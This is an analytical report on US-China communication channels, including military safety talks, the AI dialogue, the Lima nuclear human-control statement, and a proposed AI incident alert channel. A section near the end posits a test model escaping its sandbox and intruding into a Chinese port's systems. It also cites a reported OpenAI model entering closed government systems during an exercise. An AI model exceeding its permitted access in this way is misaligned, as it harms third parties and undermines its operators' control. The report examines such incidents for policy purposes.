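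The delay is a setback for those who saw the September summit as a step toward relying less on the two presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the attention to military dialogue and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Trump, by contrast, told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

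### Preventing accidents and keeping Washington nervous

One reason for regular talks is that the two militaries encounter each other often. In the two years before Woodside, Washington complained that more Chinese jets were flying dangerously close to its aircraft. An analyst interviewed by the South China Morning Post (2023) after the summit hoped that renewed contact might lead to agreement on a code of conduct. The militaries have had common rules for encounters since 2014, but in talks their officers can argue over particular cases, setting out what a pilot did and why the other side thought it dangerous. If those officers then correct their own crews, an accident becomes less likely.

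Kardon accepted that consultations and calls could make unintended escalation less likely, but thought they would remove only a small part of the risk. The effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the collisions that did not happen. A fall in dangerous intercepts after a safety meeting might also have another cause. Xi could have ordered his pilots to keep their distance while relations were improving.

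Sun and other analysts say Beijing holds the opposing view, that uncertainty keeps American commanders careful. China's 467-day suspension of military talks produced little visible evidence of this. American ships and aircraft kept patrolling near China, and the US military was still reporting unsafe intercepts weeks before Woodside. Some American commanders may have quietly cancelled or moved patrols, but outsiders would not have seen that.

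China can combine the two approaches and keep most of the benefits of each. It can send officers to safety meetings to avoid a collision that neither side wants, while preserving the uncertainty it values about whether anyone will answer Washington's call after one. Its conduct since Woodside is consistent with this. Chinese officials have attended the policy talks and the crisis working group, but Beijing has made no public commitment to answer a crisis call within a set time.

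It also carries a risk for China, since American commanders who cannot reach anyone may assume the worst and move more forces into the area. The telephone link has already been of some use to Beijing. In 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack, Milley called to say that none was coming.

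## AI talks that summits created

The United States and China had no official AI talks for China to suspend in August 2022. Biden and Xi created the talks at Woodside. No dispute ever suspended them, but they stopped after one session, and Trump and Xi had to start again in 2026. They also agreed on a link for warnings about AI incidents, but by mid-November neither government had explained how it would work.

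### Two accounts of Woodside and one meeting in Geneva

The two governments described their agreement on AI at Woodside differently. According to the American readout, the purpose of the talks was to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and make the technology safer. The Chinese readout listed government talks on AI among the areas where the two countries would strengthen dialogue and cooperation, without giving the talks a purpose. Chinese officials could therefore use the talks to raise anything connected with AI, including the advanced chips that the United States had put under tighter controls a month before.

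Officials took six months to hold their first meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

Each delegation explained how its government manages the risks of AI. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

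The choice of delegates suggests that the two governments expected to discuss different things. Washington sent specialists in technology and security, while Beijing chose the diplomat responsible for relations with the United States to lead its delegation. Export controls were an obvious topic for him, but the Americans saw them as a distraction from safety and had nothing to offer on them.

No second round followed before Biden left office in January 2025, and neither government publicly explained why. The dispute over chips probably mattered more than the American election. Both governments had learned in Geneva that China would keep raising export controls and that the Americans would not bargain over them in these talks. Although Chinese officials had little reason to put effort into talks with a departing administration, China still held climate talks, defense policy talks and the first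 call between theater commanders with it in September 2024, two months before the vote.

The two countries did cooperate on AI at the UN General Assembly, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on the subject, according to the White House. The resolutions were not binding, and diplomats could agree on them without settling the dispute over chips.

### The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons

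Biden and Xi were more specific at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the American readout. They also called, more vaguely, for developing military AI in a prudent and responsible way.

Sullivan told reporters that day that the United States and China had never before jointly made the statement about nuclear weapons (The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). A reporter noted that China had recently refused to join an international text, from a conference in Seoul, ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan would not speak for China and said only that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside and had it now.

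If the reporter was right about Seoul, Xi accepted in his meeting with Biden what Chinese diplomats had rejected at a multinational conference. He may have wanted a result from his last meeting with Biden, or preferred to settle nuclear questions directly with Washington. Both explanations fit China's preference for working through leaders, but there is no direct evidence for either motive.

The Lima sentence has three gaps. The first is that it does not define "human control". Suppose software wrongly reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, and a president has ten minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, so the government would have kept to the sentence, even though the software had heavily influenced that decision. A stricter definition might also cover the warning systems and the advice they give.

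The sentence also does not provide for verification. Unlike missile silos, which satellites can count, the software in a nuclear command system can't be seen from outside, and neither government is likely to open that system to inspectors. The presidents did not give any group of officials the job of following up, either. The Geneva dialogue was the obvious candidate, but the readout mentions it only as something the leaders were building on.

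Sullivan did not claim that the statement achieved much. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI found it very hard or impossible to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", and he thought that "you need to start somewhere". This is a fair defense. The presidents only promised not to do something that neither was planning to do, but their successors could have built on a sentence that both sides had accepted.

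Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when asked if he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI.

### The lapse, and why both sides came back

Trump took office two months later, and the AI talks lapsed without an announcement from either side. No official round appears to have taken place in 2025. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July 2026 that the governments were planning what it described as a first official AI dialogue. Because the two sides had already held talks in Geneva, it could be the first only if counted from when Trump took office.

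The United States and China had held AI talks only once, and they had no working group or schedule of meetings like the one for the military channels. The new administration could therefore drop the talks by doing nothing.

Trump and Xi agreed to revive the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. AI models had by then become much more capable. Bessent told CNBC that month of a "step function" gain in Anthropic's Mythos model and said he expected similar gains from Google and OpenAI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed weaknesses in their software, which gave it a direct interest in the damage AI could do.

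Bessent also said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them worldwide. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said instead that Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July.

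Both accounts flatter the people giving them. Bessent's later comments suggest that Washington joined the talks because China was close behind. He told *The Axios Show* that many Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, came without guardrails, and could go anywhere in the world, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). Many of these are open models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's permission. He thought Beijing had not realized how powerful the models were. He said one event that had changed Chinese minds was an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

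Beijing also worries that hostile forces could use AI for information warfare against the government. Brown reports that China's spy chief warned of this in September. Both governments therefore have reasons to talk about AI risk, but they do not mean quite the same thing by "risk".

Specialists were cautious about the Beijing agreement. *Forum*, a collection of comments published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, called the promise of the new channels "uncertain". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, writing that the meeting had helped bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Senior officials did not meet to use that framework until four months later.

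### New York, 20 September 2026

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before Xi's visit to the White House. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a means of communication, nothing like a treaty, and said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was very important for the two leading AI powers.

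Bessent later told Axios that the two men also discussed uncontrolled AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and the danger of terrorists or criminals using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Earlier that month, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans wanted AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. This removed the subject on which the Geneva delegations had talked past each other, and which Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China still came, although it got no published concession on AI. It did get other things from the same negotiators, including progress on tariff cuts, and He may have been willing to discuss AI on American terms as part of a larger negotiation. The exclusion did not settle the dispute over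 chips, as new American restrictions showed that November.

Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. The Chinese readout listed AI alongside trade and investment and did not address the American proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was about economic consultations, despite its headline.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry upgraded the discussion, calling it the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to a ministry statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Beijing had also called the Geneva meeting, just over two years earlier, a first official AI dialogue with Washington.

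The change in who conducts the talks may matter more than the numbering. China's Foreign Ministry met American security officials in Geneva, while in New York a vice premier responsible for the economy, He Lifeng, met the Treasury secretary. He Lifeng is far more senior than Yang Tao and can take a proposal closer to Xi. He also runs the economic talks, which China left in place in August 2022 while it was cutting military and climate contacts. The AI talks may therefore be safer under him if the next quarrel is about Taiwan, but less safe if it is about trade, because the same people would be handling that dispute. Neither He Lifeng's staff nor the Treasury specializes in how AI models behave, so both would need help from people who do.

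### What the presidents agreed in Washington

The White House published its account of the AI agreement late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text. The Chinese text is the seventh of eight points in the list Xinhua released. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets the two texts side by side. They differ in a few places but are close enough to suggest that officials negotiated a common draft.

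| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Task | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

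The two texts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", and the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Trump seems to mean AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human being, and if officials read the American text in that sense, the incident channel would cover very little that exists today.

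Both texts promise a "next" exchange, which makes sense only if New York was the first. Both also describe the incident channel as a future step. The morning after the White House's announcement, Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. No line or procedure existed yet, so some observers' comparison of the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" was premature.

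CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Two days later, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) covered a statement in which China called the dialogue an "important pathway."

The presidents' approval did speed things up. On 21 September Beijing had not said whether it accepted Bessent's idea of incident alerts, and by 26 September it had agreed to a channel, but only in principle. In an interview Axios published on 3 October, a week after the summit, Bessent said he was still planning to propose a process for the two countries to notify each other when something went wrong with AI, and that he thought Beijing would agree.

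Washington was also limiting where the dialogue could lead. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's delegation in Geneva had asked for governance through the UN, so the two governments remain about as far apart on this question as they were in 2024. This disagreement may not matter much for an incident channel, which needs no common rules for the technology, but it would matter for almost anything more ambitious.

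### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, and he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

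The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he called for more cooperation on trade, science and technology, and culture, but it attributes all the remarks on AI risk to Bessent. It also reports that Bessent hoped to build with China a channel for reporting risks, which would mean the channel was not yet working seven weeks after the presidents had agreed to it.

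China had not publicly taken up Bessent's agenda. Its official summary of the September agreement does not mention testing before release or human authority over decisions (EconoTimes 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). In an opinion column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system (Abiri 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*), but the column does not establish Beijing's negotiating position.

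Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements and said that US–China competition would not affect it.

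His two sentences describe different rules. "Any military decisions" would cover even the smallest battlefield choices, which "major military actions" would leave out, and he did not explain what makes an action major. Later in the interview he gave a third version, that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved", which could mean as little as a person giving the order to begin.

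China's readout does not confirm the understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The text presents this as his own view, not as something the two presidents agreed, and does not mention military decisions. The readout does report another agreement, on the action plan for the relationship, so it does not omit agreements as a rule.

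| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American source | White House readout, the same day | Bessent's television interview, the next day |
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" |
| Human role | Control | Involvement |
| Body to follow it up | None | None announced |

Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark into something more definite, or the presidents may have discussed military AI in terms that Beijing preferred not to publish. Xi's words fit either possibility. The uncertainty matters because no public Chinese text contains the leaders' consensus, so a Chinese officer who wanted to discuss the rule with an American counterpart could not cite that consensus.

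Even if Xi agreed to every word, involvement is a weaker standard than the control that Lima required. An officer who launches a group of drones and lets their software pick the targets is involved in the operation, but most people would not say that he controlled each decision to kill. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more of what armed forces do than the Lima sentence, but demands less of the people in charge. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

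BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement in Shenzhen, on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo is a minor market-news site, and neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese readout contains the phrase "minimum guardrails", so the report is weak evidence of a separate commitment.

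It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes, and five days after the presidents met, Caixin still described the exchange as set for that month. Officials may have regarded the conversations in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that super intelligence would be a focus of his talks with the Chinese there, and he travelled with Trump. But he did not describe a separate session afterwards, and Xinhua's account of the summit mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. If the summit replaced the exchange, officials have yet to hold a session of the AI dialogue outside a leaders' meeting or the preparations for one.

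### An incident alert, step by step

A hypothetical case shows how much officials still have to settle. Suppose an American company is testing a new AI model in San Francisco on a Friday night. The model is supposed to stay inside a sealed practice network, but a setup mistake gives it access to the internet. It then breaks into a Chinese port authority's computers, which it misidentifies as part of the exercise.

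The case is plausible. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered closed parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen any patient records.

Before Washington can warn anyone, the company has to notice the incident and tell the government. Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of AI models are voluntary and that the laboratories have to accept responsibility. Nothing published about the incident channel requires a company to report to the officials who run it. The company's lawyers might want to spend the weekend finding out what the model did, and by then the port's own technicians could have found the intruder and traced it to an American address.

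If the company does report promptly, someone in Washington must decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Bessent's proposal in New York covered national security events, but neither government has published a threshold. An official judging by the damage might decide that a few hours inside a port's scheduling system do not qualify. The Chinese side, however, would see an American program inside a Chinese port and have no way to tell an accident from the start of an attack, so incidents that do little damage may be among those that most need explaining.

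In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. He argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident requires notification and a common understanding of how to respond to one. A technical failure could therefore look like an attack.

Suppose Washington decides to send the warning at one o'clock on Saturday morning, when it is two in the afternoon in Beijing. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither can be on call around the clock, and the governments have not announced which offices will send and receive alerts. The Treasury knows He's staff, but other departments know more about computer intrusions. A duty officer at a Chinese economic ministry might receive a message about a port that the police or the security services are already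 investigating.

Unlike a call on the military hotline, a written warning can do some good even if nobody replies. When Austin called in February 2023, the Chinese minister refused to speak to him and the call achieved nothing. A message that an American model has escaped, that it is in the port's system and that the company is shutting it down would still inform whoever read it. But Washington would want to know that somebody had read it, and Beijing would want to know whether the company had really stopped the model and whether the model had copied anything or left a copy of itself behind. Bessent wants the notification to be swift, but no published text sets a time limit for sending one, acknowledging it or answering questions about it. Software can move through a network in minutes, and Chinese officials who have to ask for instructions before replying could easily take a day.

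Washington would also have to decide how much to tell Beijing. It would help most by explaining how the model got in, so that technicians could close the gap. But that would reveal a weakness in software that American ports may also use, and show how capable an unreleased American model is. A vaguer message would protect these secrets but help the port less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected cooperation to begin with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could hinder even that, according to EconoTimes.

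The sender also needs to know what the receiver will do with the message. Neither government has promised to keep alerts private. If Beijing published a warning, the company involved would face an outcry over evidence that Trump's officials had supplied, and those officials would then hesitate to send another. China would face the same risk if it reported a failure by one of its own laboratories.

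The port case is fairly simple because one American company ran the model and could switch it off. Bessent has described the arrangement as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. If a criminal group in a third country downloaded a Chinese open model, removed any safeguards and used it to attack American hospitals, the developer in China might know nothing about it, and Beijing could reasonably say that it had no incident to report. Washington would know about the attack but would have no model of its own to warn about. Yet Bessent has talked most about the danger of Chinese open models in the wrong hands.

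## What happened when the next shock came

Since the Woodside summit, Washington has announced its largest arms sale to Taiwan, fought a tariff war with China and tightened its controls on AI chips. Each was a shock, meaning an event outside a channel's own subject that puts the channel at risk. A resilient channel keeps working during a shock, or resumes soon afterwards without a meeting between the presidents.

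China has responded to these shocks by turning down individual meetings and visits, and once a whole set of talks, but it has not issued another list like the one of August 2022. Officers from the two militaries have kept meeting to discuss safety at sea and in the air.

### The balloon, February 2023

The first shock after Bali came while the military channels were still closed. Blinken was about to leave for Beijing when a Chinese balloon appeared over the United States, and on 3 February 2023 he postponed the trip. An American fighter shot the balloon down off the Atlantic coast the next day. Beijing said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that had strayed, according to Michigan Public's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023).

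The Pentagon requested a call between Austin and Wei Fenghe immediately after the shootdown, but Wei refused, CNN (2023) reported. Five days after the shootdown, Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman, blamed an "irresponsible and erroneous move" by the United States, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

Washington postponed a visit that both sides had planned, and Beijing refused a call during the dispute, when it might have been most useful. China had already closed the policy talks and the maritime safety meetings, so the balloon dispute did not test whether they could survive a shock, but it probably helped keep them closed. The Washington Times reported on the day of the Woodside summit that Biden's officials had pressed to reopen military communication and China had rebuffed them. A senior White House official told reporters that Biden and Xi had no calls or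 other communication between Bali and Woodside.

Other contacts recovered without the presidents. Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Vienna 95 days after the shootdown, Blinken made his trip in June, and Yellen and Kerry followed in July. Diplomatic contact was therefore fairly resilient by the second half of the definition, though three months would be a long wait in a dispute over a damaged aircraft and a missing crew. The military channels were not resilient at all, because they stayed closed until the presidents met.

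### Arms-control talks, July 2024

China halted consultations with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation after only one round, held in Washington in November 2023.

Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, made the halt public on 17 July 2024 in answer to a question from a Chinese state news agency. An American official had been complaining that China would not agree to a second round or respond substantively to American proposals. Lin said China had decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. He said the United States would have to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions for dialogue" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

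Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the sales that Washington had approved since the first round:

| Announced | Equipment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Military electronics and support | $300 million |
| February 2024 | Military electronics and support | $75 million |
| 5 June 2024 | Spare and repair parts for F-16 fighters | $300 million |
| 18 June 2024 | Drones and loitering munitions, which circle before striking | $360 million |

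Congress had also set aside $2 billion in April to finance Taiwanese arms purchases. But the sales do not explain why China picked this channel. In the same months, China held its first policy talks and maritime safety meeting with the United States since the suspension, and its defense minister met Austin.

China may have had little interest in continuing the consultations anyway. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, argues that Lin's full explanation and the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks suggest reasons other than Taiwan. The order of events supports this argument, since Lin gave the reason after the American complaint. China is also more secretive about its nuclear forces than about most subjects, so it could register a protest by halting these talks while giving up little.

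State Department spokesman Matthew Miller said the same day that China's decision "undermines strategic stability" and makes an arms race more likely. Washington kept selling weapons to Taiwan, but China did not extend the halt to other channels. Defense policy officials, climate envoys and theater commanders from the two countries all held talks in September 2024.

In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on their statement about human control of nuclear weapons, but they did not reopen the consultations in which officials could have worked out what it meant. Two years later, Trump, Xi and Putin called for fewer nuclear weapons at the end of their meeting in Shenzhen, according to a headline in The Straits Times. It is unclear whether American and Chinese arms-control officials have held a second round of consultations.

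### The defense ministers, November 2024

In late October 2024, Washington approved the sale to Taiwan of radars worth up to $828 million and air defenses worth up to $1.16 billion. The sale was much bigger than those in June and came shortly before three planned meetings between American and Chinese leaders or officers.

A US Marine Corps general and a Chinese rear admiral led their delegations at a maritime safety meeting in the Chinese naval port of Qingdao from 6 to 8 November (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). On 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and welcomed the channels that had resumed. Days later, at a conference in Laos, Chinese Defense Minister Dong Jun declined to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

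Chinese defense ministry spokesman Wu Qian said that the United States could not damage China's interests over Taiwan and then deal with its military "as if nothing is wrong", according to CGTN's *U.S. responsible for failure of the China-U.S. defense ministers' meeting* (2024). A senior American defense official told reporters, including Robertson, that he doubted this was the real reason the ministers did not meet, noting that China had previously cited sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit.

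The official had a point, since the same arms sale had not kept Chinese officers from meeting Americans in Qingdao or Xi from meeting Biden. Nghien Cuu Bien Dong, a Vietnamese website on the South China Sea, also contrasts the refused meeting with the safety talks. But the sale could still have been why China refused the meeting with Austin in particular. A photograph of the two ministers shaking hands would have suggested that China had accepted the sale, while few people would notice a rear admiral reviewing encounters at sea. Austin also had only two months left in office, so Dong had little to gain from seeing him.

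Austin called the refusal unfortunate but did not think it had "any sort of implications for the future", according to Reuters' *Chinese defense minister declines meeting with Pentagon chief* (2024). He was right about the safety meetings, which continued the following April. But Dong did not meet an American defense secretary again until about a year later, when he saw Hegseth in Malaysia around the time that Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The summit, the change of administration, or both may have helped.

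The presidents' approval in Lima protected the ministers' channel for less than a week. Dong is very unlikely to have refused such a meeting without clearance from above, so Xi probably saw no contradiction between praising military communication in general and refusing one conversation.

### Tariffs in 2025

The tariff war of 2025 slowed military contact, but neither government declared a suspension. Officers held a working-level meeting on maritime safety in April, as the escalation began. They met again in Hawaii from 18 to 20 November for both the year's second working group meeting and the annual session, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025).

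Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* describes the two countries in November as "gradually" restoring military communication after months of trade tension. The timing gives this some support, since the defense ministers did not meet until the autumn and fifteen months passed between rounds of the policy talks. But a new American administration was also filling its senior posts and deciding what it wanted from China, which could account for much of the delay.

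The safety meetings kept to their usual two a year, but none was due when the dispute was at its worst. The first took place before tariffs peaked, and the second after Trump and Xi had agreed a trade deal in South Korea. Their regularity is therefore weaker evidence of resilience than it appears. The trade negotiators did meet during the escalation, in Geneva in May, more than five months before the presidents met.

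### The record arms sale of December 2025

Chinese officers were in Washington on 15 and 16 December 2025 for the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. Late on 17 December, the State Department announced a package of medium-range missiles, howitzers and drones for Taiwan (Lee, 2025, *State Department announces $10 billion-plus arms sales package to Taiwan, angering China*). At $11.1 billion, it was the largest American arms package ever for the island. Washington may have delayed the announcement until the talks ended, but there is no direct evidence of this.

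China's defense ministry lodged a protest and promised more military training and "forceful measures", according to Arab News' *China threatens 'forceful measures' over US arms sales package to Taiwan* (2025). In 2010, Beijing broke off military contacts over a smaller arms sale to Taiwan. This time, the only known damage to the channels was a disruption to the travel plans of Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief.

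The Financial Times reported in *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package* that Beijing cancelled negotiations over a visit by Colby after the December announcement. By May 2026 he was discussing a summer visit, but Chinese officials had signalled that they could not approve it until Trump decided on the next arms package for Taiwan, worth $14 billion. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*Pentagon officials Beijing visit in doubt over 14 billion US arms package*, 2026).

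Colby still had no invitation in August after months of trying, according to Sing Tao Daily's *傳國防部次長訪華計劃受阻* (2026), a Chinese-language report that draws on Politico. He mainly wanted to speak at China's National Defense University. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official who had just been to Beijing, said Chinese officials were particularly unhappy about the December sale. But he described the visit as delayed rather than dropped, and said Beijing still planned to receive Colby both on his own and on another trip with Hegseth.

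Sing Tao Daily reported that Hegseth also had doubts about the trip. Even if Beijing had invited Colby in the summer, his department might not have sent him.

Other contacts went ahead while Colby waited. Hegseth flew to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, the first defense secretary to visit China since 2018 and the first ever to go with a president. On 28 and 29 May, about a week after the Financial Times report, the two militaries held another safety meeting in Hawaii. They agreed that good communication helps frontline troops behave more professionally, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. In July Colby received a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington.

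Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Financial Times that he suspected Beijing would use visits by Colby or Hegseth to make Washington delay, split or shrink the $14 billion package. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA specialist on China, thought Beijing knew that Trump would not end arms sales and wanted only to spare Xi the embarrassment of an announcement before his trip to Washington in September.

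Events since then do not show who was right. Wilder said Beijing hoped Trump would not approve the package before September, and he did not. But he still had not approved it by November, which fits Cooper's account. In November, the Chinese defense ministry did not confirm reports of another visit by Hegseth, but its spokesperson said China "values strategic communication with the U.S. military", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026).

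The loss of the visit mattered even though lower-ranking officials were still talking. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, another think tank, listed subjects that Colby could have raised in Beijing, including China's nuclear modernization, its cyber and space activities, and military uses of AI. The two countries no longer had a separate forum for discussing nuclear modernization, because China had halted the arms-control consultations.

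### The chip rule before Shenzhen

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access to American super intelligence technology". It was aimed at chips that reach China through other countries, and at data centers abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Suppliers now need a license to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

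Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the rule ran counter to the "common understandings" between the two sides and promised "necessary measures". China's commerce ministry referred specifically to the consensus between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry suspended a particular channel or threatened to do so.

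The military talks went ahead on schedule. Officers opened their annual maritime safety meeting in Shanghai on 18 November, two days after the rule came out, and by 20 November they had agreed on an agenda for their 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Trade officials kept talking too. On 19 November, two days after threatening countermeasures, the commerce ministry said that an agricultural group under the new Board of Trade would meet soon, Ng reported. The board had first met by video on 13 November.

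The AI dialogue is the channel closest to the dispute. If the exchange due in November were delayed, the chip rule could be one reason. AsiaOne reported that Bessent described the presidents' understanding on military AI and defended the new limits on remote access in the same CNBC interview, so he evidently saw no need to choose between the two.

Xi had strong reasons not to retaliate by cancelling talks that week. He was hosting Asia-Pacific leaders and had met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader before. Washington had also tightened its chip controls in October 2023, less than a month before the Woodside summit, and Xi still attended. When a dispute is about trade or technology, China can also retaliate with its own trade measures, so it has less need to suspend the military channels.

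China may still respond to the chip rule. In 2024 it announced its halt to the arms-control talks a month after the June arms sales, and fewer than three weeks have passed since the chip rule. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the presidents expect to meet in Miami in mid-December and discuss it. If China suspended a channel before then, it would put at risk a meeting from which it hopes to gain.

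### What China cuts now

In August 2022 China cut the lower-level military dialogues but kept the senior ones. Since the Woodside summit it has mostly done the opposite, refusing a minister-level meeting and holding up an under secretary's visit while letting the safety meetings and policy talks continue.

Turning down a meeting is easier to reverse than suspending a channel, because there is no public ban to lift. Dong can accept the next invitation. The arms-control consultations are the exception. China publicly halted them and named a condition for resuming them, and no resumption is on record. This fits the view that Beijing needs a summit to save face, but a single case is weak evidence, and China may not want the talks.

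The conditions China sets are vague. In February 2023 its defense ministry complained that Washington had not created a "proper atmosphere". In July 2024 the Foreign Ministry asked for "necessary conditions", and that November the defense ministry wanted "favorable" ones. Washington cannot tell from these phrases what it would have to do, and Beijing can decide at any time that Washington has done enough.

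The change since 2022 may have other causes. Chinese commanders may have come to value the safety meetings as encounters with American forces became more frequent. Beijing may also have concluded that the 467 days of silence had achieved little. Or it may be saving its stronger measures for a more serious dispute over Taiwan.

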